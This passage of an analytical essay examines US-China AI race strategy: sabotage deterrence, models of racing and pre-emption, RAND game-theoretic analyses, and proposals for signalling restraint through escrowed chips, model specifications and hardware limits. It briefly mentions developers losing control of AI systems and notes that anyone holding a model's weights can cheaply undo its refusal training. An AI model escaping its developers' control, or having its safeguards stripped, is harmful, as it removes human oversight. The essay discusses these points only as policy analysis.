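The 70% reflects an expectation that Chinese officials will grow more aware of what AI can do, along with doubt that they will accept futuristic-sounding arguments about dominance. For the second premise Delaney finds the strategic logic strong but thinks a government might struggle psychologically and institutionally to begin. The last figure rests on a belief that China could do appreciable damage without nuclear weapons and that Americans would very much prefer to avoid a major war. Multiplying the three gives

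0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

or about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and modest changes make a considerable difference. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%.

Delaney describes the premises as "largely independent", but multiplying the three probabilities is valid even if the premises depend on one another, because the second and third probabilities are conditional. The second is the chance of sabotage given that China fears disempowerment, and the third is the chance that the United States yields given the other two premises.

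Whether the premises are independent would matter if 70%, 60% and 60% were each estimated without assuming the other premises. The chance that all three hold could then be anywhere from zero to 60%. It can't exceed the chance of the least likely premise, and it could be zero because the chances of failure (30%, 40% and 40%) add up to more than 100%, so at least one premise might fail in every case.

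A common cause can raise or lower the chance that all three premises hold. Suppose there is an even chance that AI becomes so impressive that everyone takes superintelligence seriously. If it does, the premises have probabilities of 90%, 85% and 85%, and if it doesn't, 50%, 35% and 35%. The averages are still 70%, 60% and 60%, but the chance of all three rises to about 36%. If impressive AI instead makes the United States more determined to keep its lead, so that the two figures for yielding swap, the averages stay the same but the chance of all three falls to about 21%. It isn't obvious which case is more realistic, since the evidence that would frighten China into acting would also make the lead look more valuable to Washington.

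Delaney's definitions also leave some doubt about what the 25% measures. It is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down. Delaney presents it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but the second premise already includes a delay of that length, so the chance of such a delay is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whether or not the United States backs down. The 25% also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would most like, in which the United States expects sabotage and slows down before China attacks.

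## The case that a fast leader would leave no time for threats

Saboteurs need time to prepare, and a government under threat needs time to decide whether to give way. Fast enough AI progress might not leave time for either. The leader's new weapons and defences could make a lagging state's threats harmless while that state was still debating whether the danger was real. Some people conclude that winning the race is the safest policy, since a state that comes second may have no way to protect itself.

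### Aschenbrenner's argument for winning

The best-known early version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In his account, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, AGI would then take over AI research and produce vastly superhuman systems about a year later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects passages showing that he thought a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, and that the military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. He also argued that a healthy lead would give the winner time to make its systems safe.

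Aschenbrenner has a financial stake in the importance of AI. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis, and a reading guide from Aalborg University lists the fund at more than $1.5 billion. His stake is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

A hypothetical example shows why speed matters so much to this argument. Suppose AI systems improve fourfold a year by some measure. A state three months ahead then has systems about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If automated research makes progress ten times faster, those three months equal two and a half years at the old pace, and the leader's systems are 32 times as good. But the rival is still only three months behind, and if its own research speeds up in the same way, it will reach the leader's present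 level in three months unless the leader stops it first. So a short lead is decisive only if the leader can use its better AI to gain control over its rivals within those months.

The case for winning depends on the lead opening up suddenly. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose racing, point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that other states would see a gradual advantage coming and could interfere or develop their own systems.

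Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear that the United States would win, it should offer China and others a deal, partly to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. They would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence and receive a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. But this promise is subject to the commitment problem. Also, if the lagging states could still sabotage the project when the deal was offered, it would not be too late for threats.

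### Who has taken up the view

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reduces the case to four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. The two philosophers find versions of this case among company leaders and in official documents. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both argued that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

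Not all of them accept the whole argument. A government can want to lead in AI for growth or ordinary military strength without expecting to disarm anyone. Katzke and Futerman thought in late 2024 that this was still the dominant view in American politics. Amadori and colleagues also note that people who hope for a democratic victory rarely predict it with confidence. These people treat China as a serious contender and think winning is worth attempting because losing would be so bad.

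The premise of a decisive prize also appears in work that doesn't recommend racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, Tan (2026) accepts that the winner would dominate the loser completely, and concludes that both states would then race even if they expected a disaster.

### The "suicide region"

Tan starts from a nuclear standoff. A state that strikes first wins a prize V if it destroys the enemy's arsenal, which happens with probability p. If the strike fails, retaliation costs it D. Acting costs I in either case. If it doesn't strike, peace continues and it gains and loses nothing. Striking pays only if pV − (1 − p)D − I is above zero, so the prize has to exceed

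V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

If I = 1 and D = 100 (illustrative numbers, not Tan's), a strike that is 90% likely to succeed is justified only if the prize is worth at least about 12. That threshold rises to 102 at 50% and 910 at 10%. Each side can therefore make itself safer by protecting its weapons, which lowers p. The threshold also rises with the damage that side could do in reply.

In the AI race, each state chooses whether to deploy AGI now or wait. Let q be the chance that the system stays under control, and D the damage to each state if it doesn't. A state that deploys first expects qV − (1 − q)D − I. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything, so a state that waits gets none of the prize, V. It still suffers the same damage if its rival's system goes wrong, so it expects −(1 − q)D. The damage term is the same in both payoffs and cancels, so deploying beats waiting whenever V is greater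 than I/q, however large D is.

| Chance of success (p or q) | Prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Prize at which a state deploys AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 10% | 910 | 10 |

If a state compared deployment with nothing happening, it would use the nuclear formula and deploy only if the prize exceeded the higher threshold. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With even odds of keeping control and a prize of 50, a state expects to lose 26 if it deploys and 50 if it waits for its rival. Making the catastrophe ten times worse widens the suicide region, because the lower threshold stays at 2 while the upper one rises to 1,002. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, because it would make both governments more afraid without changing what either gains by going first.

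A state has more reason to deploy first if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own system is 55% likely to stay under control and its rival's only 50%. Going first then spares it an expected loss of 5, which is more than the cost of acting, so it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing to it. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of several company leaders, including Amodei and Altman.

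The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of the argument. It calls the hope that deterrence will save us a "comforting delusion" and recommends changing the payoffs, which is very different from Aschenbrenner's advice to win.

### What the model assumes about waiting and retaliation

The risk of catastrophe cancels out only because the model assumes that the rival will deploy. Waiting then means that the other side goes first, with the same risk of disaster, whereas in the nuclear case waiting means peace. If there were a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, leaving the waiting state no worse off, the prize needed to justify deployment at even odds of keeping control would rise from 2 to 12. With a 50% chance, it would rise to 52.

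Tan accepts part of this argument. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years from AGI, the leader could ignore the pressure and weigh the risks on their merits. But Tan expects this to change as the technology matures, because a lagging state that could see its rival was about to win might release an unsafe system of its own.

The other large assumption is that the loser can't retaliate. Tan assumes this follows from the winner's superiority in every field, so the model isn't evidence for it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even a state with massive advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

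That matters because, in Tan's equations, a cost that falls on the leader alone does not cancel. Tan applies this to a deposit that a developer would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system, but nuclear retaliation could also be such a cost. Suppose that a leader whose AGI worked, and who used it to dominate others, faced a 10% chance of retaliation costing 100. At even odds of keeping control, the threshold rises from 2 to 12. This assumes that only the leader bears the cost, but a nuclear exchange would ruin the loser too. A state might expect to be in that war whether it led or followed, in which case part of the cost would cancel again. Still, the loser, not the leader, would decide whether to retaliate.

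A nuclear arsenal might instead protect the loser by letting it keep a share of the benefits, but this helps less than one might expect. If the loser keeps 40%, as in the earlier bargaining example, the threshold rises only from 2 to 10.

A large enough prize can outweigh any finite penalty. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against MAIM on these grounds, saying that an enormous, perhaps infinite, payoff could tempt states into aggressive action that deterrence would otherwise prevent. In the nuclear formula, likewise, a prize above 910 justifies a strike that will probably fail. To reason this way, a government would have to place unlimited value on dominance but treat the loss of its own cities as a finite harm.

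Tan also leaves out sabotage. The states in the model can only deploy or wait, so we can't use it to judge whether threats would come too late.

### Whether a faster race would be a clearer one

Kreps gives a different reason for speed. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, her chapter in the same collection, she argues that the dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", when states suspect that something transformative is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, what they intend or where they draw their red lines. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, deeply uncertain about each other, went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse, because progress is in code, data and private computing clusters, where outsiders can't count it as they count missiles.

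Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to forecast how an adversary would read a blockade or a sanction. If rivals' separate systems shared some standards for testing and reporting, their forecasts might move closer together. The argument depends on enough openness for governments to follow one another's progress through indicators such as published evaluations and computing capacity. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity to shorten.

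Racing makes that openness harder to achieve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competitors in a race keep research ideas secret so that others can't copy them. Kreps concedes that a state may be worse off if it is open while its rival is secretive, and hopes that rivals will disclose information gradually. If they don't, a faster race would shorten the period of ambiguity but increase the ambiguity during it.

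Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks the pace itself is the danger. Under their policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage adds that companies used to hold models back for many months in some cases, but by 2025 outside testing typically lasted days or weeks, partly because the companies' safety processes had matured. He expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If that forecast is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and hurrying would shorten it only slightly.

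Kreps's proposal also does little to prevent preventive war, since clearer information can't reassure a state that really is about to lose its power to resist. Faster development would make that loss more sudden. The Cold War became less crisis-prone as both sides acquired arsenals that could survive an attack, so the superpowers came to see that neither could win. In a race to AGI, states might instead see that one of them could win, which would be much less reassuring.

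### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Perhaps no single level gives the first state to reach it an advantage over everyone below, though supporters of racing seem to picture one that does. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Military strength may also depend on how many drones and other weapons a country can build, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

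A gap of fifteen levels would be hard to open. Followers can learn from the models the leader publishes, or train their own on the outputs of the leader's models. They may also be able to steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies' security was generally thought to rate two or three out of five, where five means secure against the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. They added that no quick fix would raise it to four or five. Lagging states could also sabotage the leader's project, as MAIM describes.

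They admit that an intelligence explosion could open a wide gap quickly, especially if AI kept finding more efficient algorithms without needing more chips. They reply that the leader must also stay in control of what it builds. Moving that fast would leave less time to check each new system, and if the leader lost control, nobody would hold a decisive advantage. A fast leader might still win, but any estimate of its chances has to account for the cases in which the explosion ends in disaster.

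Faster development also weakens the claim that a lead makes AI safer. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. The leader could stop and use its lead for safety work, but only if it were willing to let its rivals catch up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these points into a payoff table. They start with a standard prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does, then lower the payoffs to account for the dangers of racing and the difficulty of winning. A state then gets 3 if neither races, 3 if it alone races, 1 if both do and 0 if only its rival does. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races, so a state that saw any chance of its rival racing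 would still race. Their case for holding back therefore also depends on their argument that deterrence and enforceable agreements can lower the payoff from racing alone. They also argued in 2025 that no true race had begun and that starting one could bring about the behaviour it was meant to counter.

### How winning could provoke the war

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' premises for the sake of argument. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care above all about survival, China or Russia might risk a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons to stop an American project. They would have to act before the project succeeded, since afterwards nothing would deter the United States. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the lagging states regularly entered direct military conflict.

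Better security doesn't solve the problem. It could stop rivals from erasing the lead by stealing the project's models and research, but they would then have to resort to force. Concentrating the work in a few highly secure places would also give them better targets.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The project might remain secret, which is unlikely given the buildings, power and people it would need. Or China might decide not to attack because it thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. That would require a very close race, so the United States wouldn't have the spare time for safety that Aschenbrenner wanted from a lead.

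The most serious difficulty for the policy of winning is that a comfortable lead gives others a reason to attack, while a narrow one leaves the leader no time to be careful. The leader could avoid this problem only if the jump came too suddenly for anyone to see it in time, and a government can't plan on that. The argument assumes that rivals are alert and willing to run great risks, and the war game is weak evidence that real governments would be.

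### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman say that whether states would race despite the danger depends on trust. In their trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper's table fits its explanation only if the column player's payoff comes first, so the order here is reversed.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because holding back together is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold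 back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, derive the payoffs from a few quantities instead of choosing them directly. Exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. The first gets A and the second gets B. Each can proceed at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving up some safety. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, while a cautious country facing one that accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

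(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating while its rival doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and second 2, that x is 25%, and that c is 1. The gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which is more than c, so both countries accelerate and each gets 5. If both were cautious, each would get 6.

| | Country 2 cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
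|---|---|---|
| Country 1 cautious | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If c rises to 3, caution becomes the best reply to caution. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. The two papers therefore differ less on the logic than on the size of the danger compared with the advantage of being first. If k is the left side of the condition, a country should be cautious when it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is greater than k/c. With k at 2, that threshold is 67% when c is 3, 40% when c is 5 and 10% when c is 20. When c is below 2, the threshold is above 100%, so a country should not be cautious even if it is certain that its rival will be.

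The formula also shows why a shared catastrophe can deter countries from accelerating in RAND's model but not in Tan's. If a country's rival is certain to accelerate, both incur c whether or not the country accelerates too, so c cancels out. Tan describes a race already under way, in which rivals accelerate by default, while Abraham and colleagues, in the RAND model, describe countries that can still choose whether to accelerate.

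In their model, both countries also have the same view of the danger. If Washington put c at 5 and Beijing put it at 1, Beijing would accelerate no matter how cautious it expected Washington to be. Abraham and colleagues say they left out such differences in perception.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), by another RAND researcher, models states that can attack each other's programmes. Cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most growth, but in the basic model each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. This outcome is closer to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted than to a leader securing its lead before anyone acts. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds accumulating dangers, such as misuse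 and loss of control.

Repetition makes things worse in Root's models, but in the report by Abraham and colleagues it can help, provided AGI is not too close. Countries there choose again each round until somebody develops AGI, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. In the version where each country sticks to one strategy, mutual caution lasts only if a cautious country earns more per round from ordinary AI than it would by accelerating, by at least

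(k − c) × h / (1 − h)

With k at 2 and c at 1, as in the table, the extra earnings have to be only 0.11 when h is 10%, but 1 when h is 50% and 4 when h is 80%. A threat to accelerate if a rival defects weakens in the same way, because AGI may arrive before the punishment begins.

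## The case for reassurance instead of threats

If a large lead frightens rivals into attacking, the leader could try to make its lead less frightening. Some work on this idea began as an objection to MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a standing threat to attack over ambiguous conditions could itself cause a war.

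Under MAIM, a state attacks when a rival's research reaches a dangerous stage, but nobody can say exactly what that stage looks like. Each government would therefore study the other's AI programme obsessively and sometimes read too much into what it saw. The three RAND researchers feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each of two governments has a 2% chance in any year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attacking it. The chance of at least one mistaken attack is then about 4% in the first year and 33% over ten years.

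The RAND researchers also doubted that MAIM would deter anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mazarr recounted that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

These doubts don't undercut the warning about war, because a state could be too weak to stop its rival's programme and still strong enough to bomb a few sites and start a war. MAIM's defenders argue more convincingly that great powers will make these threats anyway. If they are right, rejecting the doctrine won't remove the danger, and somebody will still have to reduce the fear behind the threats.

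### Mazarr's alternative

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Mazarr doubts that any state will gain such an advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and expects scientists and factories to still need years to turn many of its ideas into something useful. No single step would let one state impose its will on the rest. The more likely dangers are smaller ones that accumulate. Someone might use AI to invent a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, or developers might lose control of a system. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about any of these.

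Mazarr calls the alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington would make this official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested a plan to subjugate others. It would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The central element is resilience. The United States would disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure and prepare the whole of society for cyberattacks and other disruption, so that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. Mazarr argues that this is closer than MAIM to how nuclear deterrence kept the peace, because secure second-strike forces made a first strike futile, whereas MAIM would make striking first a policy.

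Under this plan, hiding data centres makes a country harder to monitor, which makes its promises of transparency less convincing. The promise not to attack AI programmes mainly protects the leading state. The lagging state worries more about what the leader's AI will do to it, and only the part of the plan on restrained use addresses that.

The plan also relies on gradual progress, so it should work best where preventive war is already least likely. Mazarr accepts that crossing a single profound threshold could change how governments behave, and that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. At the time of the essay, however, most reports on Chinese officials' views suggested that they expected a gradual contest in which the adoption of AI would matter as much as the quality of the best model. If they still think so, reassurance has some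 time to work.

### What restraint would have to prove

Patell and Guest consider a harder case, in which the leader does acquire AI that would let it overpower its rivals. They define restraint as a leading state's effort to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. It doesn't require the leader to give up its lead or stop short of superintelligence. They write about the United States but hope others will adapt the idea.

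Their proposals are mostly for the American government, even though private companies build the most advanced systems. The government can buy what the companies make, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI defence contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also think the companies and the government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. It found that the analysts treated private firms' abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing would probably not be reassured that a dangerous system belonged to a company rather than the government.

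A state leading in AI can make a promise of restraint believable by revealing something about its intentions or by changing its own incentives. Both usually involve a costly signal, an action that others have some reason to take seriously because it is costly to the state that takes it. Patell and Guest use political scientist Kai Quek's classification, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the cost and whether that cost depends on what the state does later.

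| Signal | When the leader pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Publicly vowing to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money now on research to make AI systems follow written rules |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that research staffed year after year |
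| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover them by keeping the promise | Placing AI chips in another country, which can seize them if the leader attacks |

Sunk costs and installment costs are poor signals of restraint, although they look the most sincere because the leader really does lose the money. A government that secretly intends to dominate its rivals also wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable, and it has more to gain from the delay than an honest government does, so it will pay too. Once it has its advantage, the money is gone whether or not it holds back, so the expense gives it no reason to do so.

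Tying hands gives the leader a reason to hold back, but perhaps not a strong one. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments might have no way to punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest think the leader would still lose something by breaking its promise. A survey experiment they cite found that concern for reputation can make assurances credible, and a leader might prefer outgrowing its rivals to ruling them as a hated tyrant. They doubt this would be enough by itself.

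### When the promise fails

The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* puts this into a simple game. The leader sends a signal, and the lagging state then decides whether to launch a preventive war, which would cost each side c. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it costs the lagging state V_B, which is more than c. An aggressive leader gains V_D from domination, while a restrained one gains nothing. If breaking the promise costs m, even an aggressive leader keeps it when

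V_D ≤ m

and breaks it when V_D is larger. Suppose that domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government and the penalty is 30. It breaks the promise and comes out 70 ahead. The penalty has to reach 100 before rivals can rely on it.

The power shift problem makes such a penalty hard to set. Depositing a year's national income with a neutral party would be ruinous for the United States today, but if AI made its economy twenty times larger, the deposit would equal less than three weeks' income.

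In the same game, no sunk payment can reveal whether the leader's government is honest or aggressive, because an aggressive government would make any payment that an honest one would. If war costs each side 20, an honest government will pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive government will pay up to 120, the 20 it saves plus the 100 it expects to take.

A penalty for breaking the promise usually works by making even an aggressive leader keep it, so rivals don't need to know the leader's true intentions. The penalty can expose an aggressive leader only in an unusual case. Patell and Guest imagine a government so afraid of losing its advantage if it leaves it unused that it would rather fight a preventive war now. Such a government would refuse to accept the penalty, and its rivals would learn something about its intentions from the refusal.

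The type shift problem, that a government's aims can change, adds a second condition. If p is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, the lagging state holds back from war only when

p ≤ c / V_B

Suppose the lagging state would lose 20 units from war and 100 from being trampled. It can then tolerate up to a 20% chance that the leader's aims will change. If each American presidential election has a 15% chance of producing an aggressive government, the risk from one election is tolerable, but over two elections it rises to about 28%, which is above the limit.

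This formula assumes that a government that turns aggressive will certainly dominate its rivals. That assumption is too strong if the penalty already meets the condition V_D ≤ m, because even an aggressive government would then keep the promise. A change of aims is most dangerous when new leaders value domination more than anyone expected when the penalty was set.

### Taking the option away

A leader could avoid the problem of incentives by making an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lacked the abilities an attack would require, such as the ability to design unprecedented weapons. Or it might let the systems have these abilities but guarantee that they would refuse to use them for an attack, even if the operator asked. Rivals who were sure of either guarantee would no longer need to fear an attack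 using those systems.

Reassuring rivals would be extremely difficult. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and make sure no others existed, which might mean tracking most large computing clusters in the United States. The leader would not want inspectors to learn how its best models worked.

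A model that never helped with an attack could still contribute to ordinary science that people then turn into weapons. A guarantee broad enough to prevent that might also stop much medical and industrial research. The model might also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation to pass the guarantee on to the next, but this would deliberately make AI systems harder to change. Developers need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and someone could use the same method to lock in bad principles permanently.

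### Steps the United States could take soon

Patell and Guest therefore propose combining several weaker measures. Diplomacy is the easiest to begin. Private assurances are easy to give but prove little. Regular meetings would give rivals some evidence of whether American aims were changing, and would give Washington some idea of whether rivals believed its assurances. Diplomats could also draw attention to uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

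Developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The United States has already accepted the principle in the UN Charter. To work as a guarantee, the rule would have to apply to the versions the armed forces use and withstand attempts to remove it. A weaker rule could still be a useful signal. If removing it required a public process, with audits and few people allowed to use the unrestricted version, rivals might get some warning.

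Hardware could enforce limits that don't depend on a model's good behaviour. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would build mechanisms into AI chips to control what the chips can run. The technology might take several years to develop. The chips would have to block work on dangerous capabilities while allowing general research, which again raises the problem of dual-use science.

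Other measures concern who decides to use force. The president could appoint officials who have spent their careers arguing for respect for sovereignty, although foreign governments might not notice, and even these officials might behave differently once they had overwhelming power. The Defense Department could also accept more oversight of its special access programmes, which protect its most secret weapons. It can limit what it reports about some of them to a handful of members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest ending that exception for weapons derived from AI and declaring that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression. They acknowledge that a new rule for AI weapons might convince rivals that those weapons were about to arrive.

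Congress could strengthen its power over war. Presidents have used force without its prior approval, including in Libya in 2011, in Syria in 2018 and against Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. A new law would have to cover the kind of attack that AI makes possible. One bill, introduced in 2014 and never enacted, would have applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by autonomous systems might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert action is another gap, since the president can limit notice of an especially sensitive operation to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing the restriction.

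These checks would make a surprise attack harder to arrange and more embarrassing to justify. They probably wouldn't stop a determined president who had the support of Congress. Patell and Guest claim only that several of these checks together may be adequate.

### Measures that depend on new technology

Escrow would give the leader a material reason to keep its word. The United States would hand something valuable to an independent party and forfeit it by attacking. If the deposit were money, the United States could wait to get it back and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips, which the United States could house permanently in a country it didn't control and continue to use remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

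The chips would have to be worth more to the leader than domination and stay out of its reach. A state strong enough to dominate a rival might take them back, though the host could destroy them as soon as an attack began. Patell and Guest suggest making the deposit grow with the economy, or including things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The host would also need to defend the chips against everyone else. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf suggest this is a serious problem.

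*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a related plan in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI research public and deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction". They also let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Chips in escrow would leave the leader ahead but expose part of its strength, whereas this plan would remove most of the lead and make the vulnerability mutual. It would probably reassure a lagging state more but be much harder for the leader to accept.

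Active shields are weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. The engineer Eric Drexler described the idea in the 1980s. A shield might fire only after detecting an attack, or a missile might disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. States already put locks on nuclear weapons, but these prevent unauthorised use by individuals and don't limit the military as a whole.

Rivals would have to be able to confirm that a weapon was a shield and that its owner couldn't remove the limits. Shields would also have to make up most of the arsenal, or the leader could attack with the rest. They would have to be very hard to fool, because the owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock its weapons, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A geographical limit is more promising than a general ban on striking first, since enforcing it requires only the weapon's location, not a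 judgment about who started the war.

Automatic degradation would instead leave the weapons free to fire but disable something valuable if the leader struck first. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres. The detector would have to recognise a real first strike and ignore fakes, because an enemy that could trigger the switch could disarm the United States. An override would protect against false alarms but would also let an aggressive government avoid the penalty. The nearest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

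Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would give up this much control today, and they don't say it should. These ideas are for a crisis in which preventive war seems close and weaker promises have failed.

### Preparing for the worst without asking for trust

RAND has also developed an approach that depends less on a rival's trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States faces danger from an all-out race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their aim is for the United States to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options as possible for later, rather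 than to win the race or slow it down.

Restraint and Rideout address different fears, and a country can follow both policies. Patell and Guest want to convince rivals that American AI won't destroy them, while Frelinger and Mueller want to make sure rivals can't gain much by attacking the United States. Restraint fails if nobody believes it, but resilience can limit the damage from an attack even when trust is absent. Countermeasures are also useful if the United States is the one falling behind.

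They are in some tension, however. Suppose the leader makes its data centres very hard to sabotage and learns to defeat its rival's newest weapons. The rival then has fewer ways to stop the leader from dominating it, and may be more frightened. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review on a blog, makes a similar objection, warning that Beijing could see hardened infrastructure as preparation for a bid for technological monopoly. It adds that if AI begins to improve itself at machine speed, a state that survives the transition might only postpone its irrelevance.

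Rideout would be more reassuring if the lagging state adopted it too. If China could absorb an attack and counter new American weapons, it would have less reason to fear an American lead. The United States would have to welcome, or at least tolerate, Chinese defences that reduced its advantage.

A government might invest in resilience even if it had no interest in reassuring rivals. RAND has argued in later work that, as damaging AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them could be a source of national advantage. Its broader "Freedom of Action" strategy also emphasises keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the strategy as calling for the United States to prepare society for disruption, get a clearer picture of AI and computing power at home and abroad, and build the technology to verify possible agreements. The verification tools could make promises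 of restraint easier to check, but the strategy also aims to secure American geopolitical advantage, which is unlikely to reassure a rival.

### Why the promise might not be believed or offered

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility that states could build trust deliberately. But they accept that, in their own model, most of their measures would probably not completely reassure rivals who are confident that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to trample them.

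Restraint also does not reduce a rival's fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, and that fear could still lead the rival to sabotage the project. The leader would need to offer separate evidence that its development was safe.

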